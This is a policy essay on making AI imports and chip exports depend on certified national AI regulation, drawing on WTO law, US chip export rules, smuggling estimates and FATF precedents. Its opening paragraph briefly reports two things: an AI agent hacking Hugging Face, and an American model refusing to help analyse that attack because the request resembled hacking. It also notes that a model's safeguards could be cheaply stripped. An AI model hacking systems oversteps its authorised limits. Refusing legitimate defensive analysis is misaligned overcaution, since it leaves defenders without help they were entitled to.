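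Removal can also weaken security. After an OpenAI agent hacked it in the summer, Hugging Face asked an American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused because the request looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. But the committees found that someone could strip most of the safeguards from a newer model by the same developer for about $4,400. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google and others, urged the government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models.

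Removing models already in use could be especially wasteful under a certification system, because a country can lose its certificate and then regain it. If Lorvia lost its certificate in March and regained it in September, a foreign company might spend six months removing a Lorvian model that then became legal again. An import rule could at first ban only new purchases and new versions, much as an American aviation downgrade freezes a country's air services at existing levels. Companies would have to remove models already in use only if the problem lasted or the model was plainly dangerous.

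Free models also weaken the penalty. If Airbnb stopped using Qwen, Alibaba would lose influence but no payments from Airbnb, so it would have less reason to press Beijing for a better regulator. This may change because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### A product designed with AI

No inspection could distinguish a pump designed with an uncertified model from an identical one designed without it, so the importer would have to collect declarations from every company in the supply chain. The proof would be design files and software records, which the manufacturer keeps and could edit.

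American law puts a similar burden on importers of goods from Xinjiang, in western China, by presuming that the goods were made with forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. That rule can rely on the location of factories, whereas an engineer can use a Lorvian model from anywhere.

Errors would also add up quickly. Suppose a machine has parts from 40 suppliers and each supplier's declaration has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so more than half of these machines would arrive with at least one false declaration, even if nobody had lied. An import rule should probably cover only products that contain a model or connect to one.

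### The EU's condition on personal data

The European Union already makes part of its digital trade depend on an assessment of other countries' laws and regulators. Its rules limit the transfer of personal data abroad. The European Commission can lift most of these limits for a country by issuing an "adequacy decision", a finding that the country protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains.

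The Commission examines the country's privacy law, the powers of its police and intelligence services, the independence of its data regulator, and whether foreigners can get a remedy in court. It then drafts a decision, asks the EU's data protection authorities for an opinion, and must get approval from member states. It must review each decision at least every four years.

The European Commission is slow to recognize other countries' data protection as adequate. By early 2026, fewer than 20 countries and territories had an adequacy decision. Japan's took about two years from the start of formal talks in 2017, and South Korea's nearly five. South Korea's privacy authority at first lacked the necessary independence and powers. The country strengthened it in 2020, and the Commission adopted its decision in December 2021. South Korea had other reasons for the reform, but an AI certifying body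 would hope to prompt similar changes.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, after challenges by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) reports that the court found American surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. The Commission adopted a third arrangement on 10 July 2023.

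Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged that one too. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the next month. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, described the arrangement as politically vulnerable to changes in Washington.

Transatlantic business continued after both annulments because companies could use other legal routes, mainly standard contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Those contracts were also risky, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers that relied on them. Still, a country without an adequacy decision can keep trading if its companies take extra precautions. Lorvia's developers would have no such alternative under the IAIO's import ban.

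The American case also shows that officials may certify an important trading partner too readily. The Commission approved the United States three times, and only the courts withdrew approval. A certifying body for AI would face similar pressure to approve countries with large markets, and developers or citizens might challenge its findings in national courts.

### Would world trade law allow it?

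The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both generally forbid members from treating one member's products worse than another's, so a ban on Lorvian AI would need an exception.

Trager and colleagues argue that import restrictions tied to certification appear lawful. The relevant WTO agreements allow measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think restrictions based on agreed international standards would probably pass this test if they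 really reduced risk. They assume that trade law covers AI, but concede that this is debatable.

The most relevant ruling is the WTO Appellate Body's 1998 decision on American shrimp imports. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and four Asian countries complained. The Appellate Body accepted that a state could in principle make imports depend on how the exporting country regulates production, but it found that the United States had applied its law arbitrarily. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as their own, negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and refused certificates without a hearing or written reasons. They had also kept out shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if it came from an uncertified country.

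The United States then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness and to admit turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries. The Appellate Body upheld the revised system in 2001. The ruling suggests that the certifying body should give Lorvia a hearing and written reasons. It does not guarantee that an AI ban would be upheld, because the Appellate Body applied an exception for natural resources, which is easier to meet than the necessity test.

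Lorvia's careful developer is in a similar position to the fishermen with turtle-safe nets. Importing states would face less legal risk if they admitted its models after an independent test, but the developer would then have less reason to press its government for reform.

Import bans would be hardest to defend for products designed with AI. If two pumps are identical, banning one does not protect anyone from the pump itself. The importing state would have to argue that the ban reduces risk indirectly, by pushing Lorvia to regulate its developers.

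A state must also apply the same standard at home. In 2005, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals, but found that the country had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic horse-race betting equally. A government that banned Lorvian models but exempted a similar domestic one could lose a dispute for the same reason.

International standards might help less than Trager and colleagues hope. A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on such standards, but in a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an organisation setting international standards must be open to all WTO members. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might start the IAIO. If other states could join only by invitation, its standards would probably not count as international under the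 agreement.

A state could also invoke national security. Trager and colleagues quote the GATT exception that allows "any action which it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the GATT limits this to particular circumstances, including nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that judges could check whether such an emergency existed, and Russia won because the panel found that one did. In 2022, another panel rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency. A permanent rule on civilian AI would be hard to fit into this exception, though a government might invoke the exception after a serious attack.

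The United States maintains that each state may judge its own security interests, and it can block rulings against it. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal to the empty body, which leaves the case unresolved, as the United States did with the steel ruling. The EU, China, Japan and some other members have set up an interim appeal system among themselves, but the United States has not joined. China could therefore get a binding ruling against a European ban on its models, but not against an American ban if the United States appealed.

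## Can chip exports depend on the buyer's AI regulation?

A government that struggles to stop Lorvian AI at its border could instead refuse to export the chips that Lorvian developers need. This would be easier to enforce than an import ban, because chips can't be downloaded, Lorvia can't make its own, and customs officers can count the ones that arrive.

Hardly any other country could make them either. A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the world's AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. TSMC depends on a few suppliers that would be almost as hard to replace.

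| What an AI chip needs | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Cadence, Synopsys | United States |
| A chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the part that calculates | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
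| Packaging that joins the two parts | TSMC | Taiwan |

ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, which each cost more than $150 million and take 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four chip designers in the table used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the packaging that leading AI chips require. So the exporting governments would have few companies to watch. The United States can also control many chips made abroad, because its export law covers those that depend on American technology.

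### What the United States has asked of buyers

An exporting government can require buyers to guard the chips against theft and resale. It can also favour allies or countries that invest in its economy, or consider how the buyer's country regulates AI. American chip rules have relied on security and political conditions, and none of the main rules issued between 2022 and November 2026 appears to have depended on the quality of a country's AI regulation.

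The most ambitious attempt was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, a week before it left office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, from its limits on chips. It barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and capped sales to about 120 other countries.

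A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that companies could apply for a special status for their data centres, and that the rule set security requirements for storing advanced chips. But whether a country faced a cap did not depend on how well it regulated AI, and an ally could be exempt without having any AI law.

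Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule.

The administration then negotiated with governments one at a time. That May, the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones it was building at home, and to align its security rules more closely with American ones. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, with security and reporting requirements. The next month, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. None of these deals depended on the quality of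 the AI regulator in the buyer's country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the diffusion rule and adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in those countries without a licence if the exporter files reports.

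Singapore's case suggests that these concerns have little to do with AI regulation. Singapore led much of the international network's joint testing of AI agents, so it would probably do well on technical skill in an audit. Yet it now faces stricter chip controls than many countries that have never tested a model.

The November rule judges foreign governments only on how well they help to enforce American export controls. The bureau will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. A certifying body could use similar penalties, but a country could meet the bureau's standard perfectly while leaving its own AI developers unsupervised.

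### A bill that looks at the buyer's AI laws

At least one American bill would make chip exports depend on AI regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would mainly ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws to protect the public. Section 4 would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without "statutes or regulations that are comparable" to those laws.

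Under the bill, the laws must require the government to review and approve AI products before release, and must ensure that workers share in the economic gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and local communities could reject them.

This is close to a market access condition, but it would work badly as a test of AI regulators. A country could have a strict system for approving frontier models and still lose access to chips because it subsidised a data centre. The bill also requires only that the laws be in effect, so Lorvia could qualify with a statute its office never applied. It gives no procedure for deciding which foreign laws are comparable, so the Commerce Department, which would enforce the ban, would presumably decide. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new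 datacenters*, a report republished by Senator Sanders's office, describes China as one of the countries that would lose access. China already screens some AI models before release, but it would probably fail on other points, such as independent unions.

The timing is also odd, because the export ban would begin on the day the bill became law, before the United States had passed the laws it was demanding from others. Few countries, if any, would meet all the conditions on that day, so the ban could initially cut off almost all of them. An agreed standard and a grace period would avoid this.

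The bill has little chance of passing in this form. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors. But most lawmakers in both parties had already rejected a moratorium, according to Fortune (2026). Their objections mainly concern domestic data centres, so they are weak evidence of how Congress would vote on a separate bill only on exports.

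### How a certification condition could work

The exporting governments would first have to choose which orders the condition covers. A university ordering 50 chips poses little danger, and checking every small order would waste officials' time. The condition could start at about 1,000 advanced chips, the number at which the IAIO proposal would require a data centre to have a licence. Officials would need to add up orders by related companies, because a buyer could otherwise avoid the condition by placing ten orders for 900 chips each.

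They would then decide what a certificate allows. At present, a buyer in Malaysia usually has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision. Buyers in a certified country could instead have advance permission for any order that met published security conditions. Buyers in an uncertified country would normally be refused, with exceptions for uses such as running a hospital's computers.

Under the IAIO's export clause, an exporter could still refuse a certified state. If a certificate guaranteed access instead, an exporter might have to supply a country that had a good AI regulator but whose customs service let smugglers through. A reasonable compromise would be for the certificate to settle only whether the buyer's AI regulation is adequate. The exporter could still refuse an order because of the risk of diversion or military use, but it would have to give its reasons in writing and could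 not demand an investment in return for a licence.

Suppose Lorvia earns its certificate and one of its developers orders 5,000 chips. The exporter would check the data centre's security and whether the chips from the developer's previous order were still where they should be. It would not need to study Lorvia's AI law, because the certifying body would already have done so.

### Renting chips abroad

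A country without a certificate might not need to import chips, because its developers could rent chips in other countries over the internet. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Banking Committee's chairman cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

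The November rule is meant to close this gap. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a lot of computing to companies based in China, another country under an American arms embargo, or Macau. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

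12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

The rule counts data centres together if they are linked closely enough to work as one. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, though using them for a single large training run would be harder.

A certification scheme could copy this approach and apply the condition to the customer's home country. A Lorvian developer would then lose access to rented chips when Lorvia lost its certificate. But if the chips are in Tarsia, Tarsia's regulator could supervise the training. A better rule might let the Lorvian developer rent the chips if Tarsia's regulator agreed to evaluate the model and could stop its release. A careful Lorvian developer could then still train models, and Lorvia would still have some incentive to regain its certificate because the data centres and their jobs would be in Tarsia.

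The scheme would also have to cover American cloud companies' data centres in Lorvia, at least when the companies rented computing power to Lorvian developers. If the companies could keep sending chips to those data centres, as they can in Malaysia under the November rule, local customers might hardly notice the loss of the certificate.

### When a country loses its certificate

An exporter cannot easily take back chips that are already in a Lorvian data centre, but it can stop new deliveries and forbid the owner to sell the old chips or pass them to another company. The November rule goes further for rented computing. It applies if a data centre changes its customers after delivery, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future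 export restrictions".

Lorvia's existing data centres could get a similar period to show that their work was safe. Hospitals and other ordinary users could carry on, while developers would need permission from the exporting government to train a new frontier model. A data centre that ignored this rule would risk losing future chip deliveries, so the threat would be strongest where the owner planned to expand. Exporters should probably keep providing security updates, because withholding them would make the models on those chips easier to steal.

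The chips a country already has also matter less than one might expect, because the industry is growing so fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Suppose Lorvia's purchases grew at that rate, from 1 unit of computing power in the first year to 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third. It would then have 9.75 units and plan to buy another 15.6 in the fourth year. If it lost its certificate for that year, it would end with 9.75 units instead of about 25.4, or 38% of what it had planned. A suspension would therefore hurt Lorvia within a year, even if it kept all its chips.

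### How many chips get through anyway?

Smugglers have moved enough chips into China to weaken the American controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other estimates how many dealers in China sell banned chips and how many each one sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In its central case, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but the true share could plausibly be 10% or 80%.

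Trade records also suggest that smuggling is widespread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A gap of more than $3 billion is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that are common in customs records.

At the December hearing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls but could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

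Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The missing chips may not all have gone to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned of the American investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, at least five months later.

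Smuggling would be a problem for certification even if every certificate were deserved. An auditor who found that Singapore tested models well would still not know whether a company there was sending chips elsewhere. The exporting states would need separate checks on where chips go, because one certified country with weak customs controls could supply several that had lost their certificates.

Still, a leaky ban can be costly for buyers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers also have trouble getting repairs and risk losing a shipment. A criminal group might accept these problems, but a Lorvian company that wants to borrow money to build a large data centre would find them much harder to accept.

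### Other chips and better algorithms

A country that lost access to American technology might turn to China, but China has little to offer for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese developers want more chips than they can get, so Huawei has little reason to export many. That could change within a few years if Chinese factories make more high-bandwidth memory, which seems to be one of their main shortages. An export condition that China did not also impose would then push uncertified countries towards Chinese suppliers.

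Better algorithms are harder to counter. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years and 100 in four. Lorvia could then train it on the chips it already had. So a chip ban can keep a country behind the frontier, which advances as others buy more chips, but can only delay its access to any particular dangerous ability. Chips would still limit how many copies of the model Lorvia could run at once.

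### Would the sellers agree?

Chip companies lose money when their government closes a market, and they lobby against such bans. But they would lose little from a ban on sales to a small country while demand is so high. Nvidia reported an expected backlog of $500 billion in orders for 2025 and 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank. If Lorvia's order fell through, another customer would probably buy the chips.

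It would be harder to make chip exports to a very large market depend on the buyer's AI regulation. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200 chips for China by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, announced later that month that production would restart. Nvidia could have sold more of its newer chips elsewhere instead, so it evidently valued its future in China. Such a company would resist a condition that could close the Chinese market after one bad audit, and it would have more influence in Washington than a certifying body.

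### Does the condition keep poorer countries dependent?

A serious objection is that this scheme would give even more power to countries that already have most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. To buy chips for its universities and companies, a poor country might have to satisfy foreign auditors by spending scarce money on model evaluators before it had any frontier developers to regulate.

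The size threshold would help with small orders. For larger orders, supporters can reply that buyers already depend on decisions in Washington, which can change with a new president or a trade deal. Certification could improve their position by giving them a right to buy chips if they met published standards. Trager and colleagues also want the IAIO or a separate organisation to share safe AI technology internationally and give states broad access to its benefits.

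To make this a real guarantee, exporters would have to promise certified states a decision within a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, and let them appeal against a refusal. A licence is also little help if chipmakers have already sold their next two years of production. Exporters might therefore need to reserve a small share of production for certified countries that import all their chips, or guarantee them rented computing power until their chips arrive.

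Buyers would have good reason to doubt such a promise, since the United States abandoned its own worldwide chip export rule two days before companies had to comply. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and developing countries have complained for decades that suppliers withhold it. A guarantee on chips should at least include public figures on how many orders from certified countries each exporter approved, refused or left waiting.

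## Would certification bind the leading AI powers?

Losing foreign customers, advanced chips or rented computing power would hurt the leading AI powers, chiefly the United States and China, least because they depend least on other countries for them. They host most of the frontier developers and have enormous home markets. A certification scheme could therefore end up supervising AI everywhere except in the countries that build the most dangerous models.

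### Access and cost

A government has reason to meet the standard when

L > C,

where L is the value of the access it would lose without a certificate and C is the cost of complying. C is a net figure: what the country spends and gives up, minus whatever it gains from safer AI at home. For a small importer, C is mostly the salaries of evaluators. A state with frontier developers also has to count delayed releases, the risk of exposing trade secrets and the ground it might lose to a rival.

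The numbers in this table are invented and are given in billions of dollars a year. Tarsia, Lorvia's neighbour, is now a mid-sized economy with several developers of its own.

| State | Chips and computing it would lose | Sales abroad it would lose | L | C | Does it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorvia, a small importer | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Yes |
| Tarsia, a mid-sized economy | 12 | 8 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
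| A leading AI power | 5 | 25 | 30 | 100 | No |

The leading power would lose more by refusing certification than Lorvia and Tarsia would combined. It still refuses because it would lose far more by slowing down its developers.

These figures assume that other states are certain to impose the ban. If a government puts the chance at p, it compares its expected loss, pL, with the cost of complying, C. At p = 0.4, Lorvia expects to lose 3.2 and still complies. Tarsia expects to lose 8, which is less than its cost of 10, so it stops complying. If enforcement became less likely, Tarsia would therefore stop complying before Lorvia did. Governments would probably be least willing to enforce a ban against a leading power, since their own companies would lose access to the best models.

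The leading power might change its mind if other states jointly raised L. Suppose its chip suppliers and largest foreign markets could together impose a loss of 120. It would comply if it put the chance of their acting above 83%. It might also do so if C fell. Suppose 60 of the 100 in C comes from the fear that a rival will pull ahead. If the rival accepts the same audits at the same time, C falls to 40, and a threatened loss of 50 would be enough.

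### Who gets onto the grey list?

From 2010 to 2020, FATF put 65 jurisdictions on its grey or black list. None belonged to the G7, and only Argentina and Türkiye belonged to the G20. Twenty-eight were in the bottom half of the world's economies by size.

FATF has never listed Britain, the United States, Singapore or Hong Kong, where dealers handled about 75% of global currency trading in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Currency trading does not measure laundering, and rich countries can afford better supervisors, so these four have partly earned their absence from the lists. But a weakness in one of them can do much more damage than the same weakness in a listed country such as Haiti.

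FATF does not exempt countries for being large, and its size thresholds now favour poorer countries. Among countries that do badly enough to qualify for a special review, FATF gives priority to those that are FATF members, have a high income or have more than $10 billion in financial assets (FATF, 2024). It leaves out the least developed countries unless it agrees that they pose a significant risk, and it can then give them two years instead of one to improve. FATF expects these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British think tank, wanted FATF to also set higher standards for the financial centres that help move illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024).

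Powerful states escape at an earlier step, because the tests for a special review are designed to detect widespread failure. For the current round, FATF lowered one trigger from 20 weak ratings on the 40 Recommendations to 15, but a rich country with one dangerous gap in an otherwise good system can still stay well below that threshold.

Some members tried to change this during a review of the procedures that began in 2019. Under their plan, a low rating on any one outcome would have sent an FATF member to special review, with the risk of grey listing if it did not fix the problem within 12 months. The United States would have faced special review in 2016 because its authorities could not reliably find out who owned companies. Canada, Austria, China and Saudi Arabia would have faced it for other faults. Britain and several regional bodies supported the plan, but other members blocked it.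 FATF also rejected a plan to add the ownership of companies and trusts to its most important Recommendations. FATF decides by consensus, so a few governments could protect themselves from a stricter rule.

### The United States and its shell companies

The United States did begin to reform after its low FATF rating in 2016. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, and from January 2024 companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, who owned them. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records an upgrade that March from non-compliant to largely compliant on the Recommendation about company ownership.

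The Treasury then exempted domestic companies in March 2025. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Some foreign companies still have to report their owners, but only those who are not American.

FATF published its new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that effectiveness on company ownership is low again. The assessors estimated that the reporting duty now applies to 11,667 foreign companies a year, while the original rule would have covered 32 million companies. They asked the government to end the exemption for American owners. FinCEN, which has received about 15 million reports from domestic companies, is instead preparing to delete the information it holds about American owners.

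The United States was well short of a special review, with weak ratings on 10 of the 40 Recommendations, five fewer than the trigger. Its effectiveness was rated substantial or high on nine of the 11 outcomes. Much of this is deserved. The assessors praised its financial intelligence, law enforcement and asset recovery, and PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that FATF considers the system mature and highly capable apart from its gaps. But the other two outcomes were rated low, including the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar professions. Either low rating would have sent the country to review under a plan that FATF's members rejected.

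The United States instead goes into enhanced follow-up, with three years to deal with the main faults. That deadline falls in late 2029, under a new president. The Treasury did not seem worried when it announced the result in November, under a headline about FATF recognising the effectiveness of the American system.

Another government could have tried to force a review after the 2025 exemption, because FATF lets any member nominate a country that has "substantially backtracked" since its evaluation. By early 2023, the only country FATF had grey-listed after a nomination was Pakistan, in 2018, at the request of the United States. Members can block a listing, but once a regional review group agrees on a proposal about a country, other members can change it only by consensus. A powerful country's allies would therefore have to object before the group agrees.

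American police and anti-corruption campaigners had also wanted the ownership law, so FATF was not solely responsible for it. At most, FATF helped bring about the reform, and it had no means of preventing a later reversal.

FATF has acted against one major power, Russia, though not because of an audit. Russia did fairly well in its 2019 evaluation. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the suspension is still in place (FATF 2026). FATF has not put Russia on its black list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. Western sanctions have done far more than FATF to cut Russian banks off from international finance.

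### Aviation and bank capital

Large countries have faced tougher treatment in aviation. The FAA downgraded India to Category 2 in January 2014 and restored its rating 14 months later, after the Indian regulator had hired more inspectors. India is a huge country, but its airlines wanted more American routes. The FAA also downgraded Mexico, one of the world's 20 largest economies, in 2021.

But a low ICAO score does not always lead to a penalty. Canada's effective implementation (EI) score fell from about 95% in 2005 to roughly 65% in its 2023 audit, according to Canadian press reports, which put it below the global average. The FAA still left Canada in Category 1. This could be favouritism towards a close ally, but the FAA makes its own assessments and may have rated Canada's inspectors more highly than its paperwork.

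Russia has an open significant safety concern and a Category 2 rating, both from 2022. Before the downgrade, the United States and the EU had closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war in Ukraine, so Russia had few Western routes left to lose.

The United States has never faced a comparable penalty, even after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's safety assessment to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators later carried out their own review instead of simply accepting the FAA's approval. But these governments acted against one type of aircraft and did not restrict American airlines over the FAA's failure. Similarly, a government that would never ban all American AI models might well ban one that had caused an accident.

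Banking is a purer test of peer pressure, because a bad result carries no formal penalty. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses and reviews whether its members' rules match those standards. In December 2014 it found the EU "materially non-compliant", mainly because EU law let banks hold too little capital against some loans and derivatives trades. It found the United States "largely compliant" overall but gave it lower grades for its rules on securitisation (turning bundles of loans into bonds) and on one method of measuring market risk.

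The EU kept its main exemption for derivatives and renewed it in a 2024 law that brought in later Basel standards. Both the EU and the United States missed the January 2023 deadline that the committee's members had agreed for those standards. China, Brazil and Switzerland, by contrast, had all received a "compliant" grade in 2013, partly by amending their rules during the review. Large states will evidently accept outside criticism when the correction is easy to make. It was probably easy for China, whose big banks already held a lot of capital and wanted to expand abroad.

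### Where the leading powers are vulnerable

The asymmetry is easy to exaggerate, because pressure through access can push some much richer states to reform, as well as states like Tarsia. Russia was on FATF's first blacklist in 2000, passed a law against money laundering the next year and came off the list in 2002. More recently, FATF has listed wealthy places such as Monaco and the United Arab Emirates, and G20 members such as Türkiye and South Africa. All four carried out reforms and left the list. FATF added oil-rich Kuwait in February (FATF, 2026). *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC* (Prickett, 2026) attributes the four removals in October to stronger controls on financial crime.

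The United States and China also depend on other countries. American chip designers rely on a Taiwanese factory, Dutch machines and South Korean memory. China wants more advanced chips than it can make, but it dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 China announced much tighter export controls on them. It suspended the new controls for a year after the United States agreed to pause some of its own restrictions. Each country could evidently hurt the other enough to change its policy.

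A certifying body would find this dependence hard to use. Taiwan relies on American support for its defence, and the Dutch machines contain American technology, which gives the US government some control over where they are exported. Neither government is likely to cut off supplies to American companies because an auditor found fault with an American agency. A state that fears a cut-off can also spend money to reduce L, as China is doing by building its own chip industry.

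The EU may have more leverage as a market. It has about 450 million people, and since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to restrict models on the EU market. Anu Bradford, in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), argues that companies often apply the EU's rules worldwide because they want its customers and separate products are costly. But a developer can offer a restricted version of a model in Europe or release it there later. The EU can therefore change what leading developers sell in Europe more easily than it can change how the United States or China supervises them.

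Enforcement might also weaken under pressure from the leading AI powers. In 2012 the EU extended its carbon market to foreign airlines flying to and from its airports. The US Congress moved to let the government forbid American airlines to take part, and China told its airlines not to comply. That November the EU suspended the charge on flights to and from countries outside Europe, which it might not have done if only a small country had objected.

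Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that governments with very large internal markets, then the United States and the EU, decide whether international rules work. If they agree, they can press reluctant states to follow, often through a small club such as FATF. Otherwise, the result is usually rival standards or a "sham" standard that nobody enforces.

Beth Simmons's *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) assumes a dominant financial centre that writes rules for its own market and would rather change other countries' rules than its own. If other countries profit from lax rules and this harms the dominant centre, the centre puts political pressure on them. Money laundering is one of her examples. Her model explains why the United States would push Pakistan onto FATF's grey list, but it includes no mechanism by which Pakistan could do the same to the United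 States.

Both accounts concern finance and trade when China was much weaker. If they carry over to AI, an agreement between the United States and China would matter much more than the exact wording of the penalties. Each country could help enforce rules against Lorvia, but the main pressure on either would have to come from the other.

### Is a scheme for everyone else worth having?

Without the leading powers, certification would miss most of the danger. Epoch AI estimates that only about 18% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is outside the United States and China. Even perfect regulation of that 18% would not stop an American or Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model.

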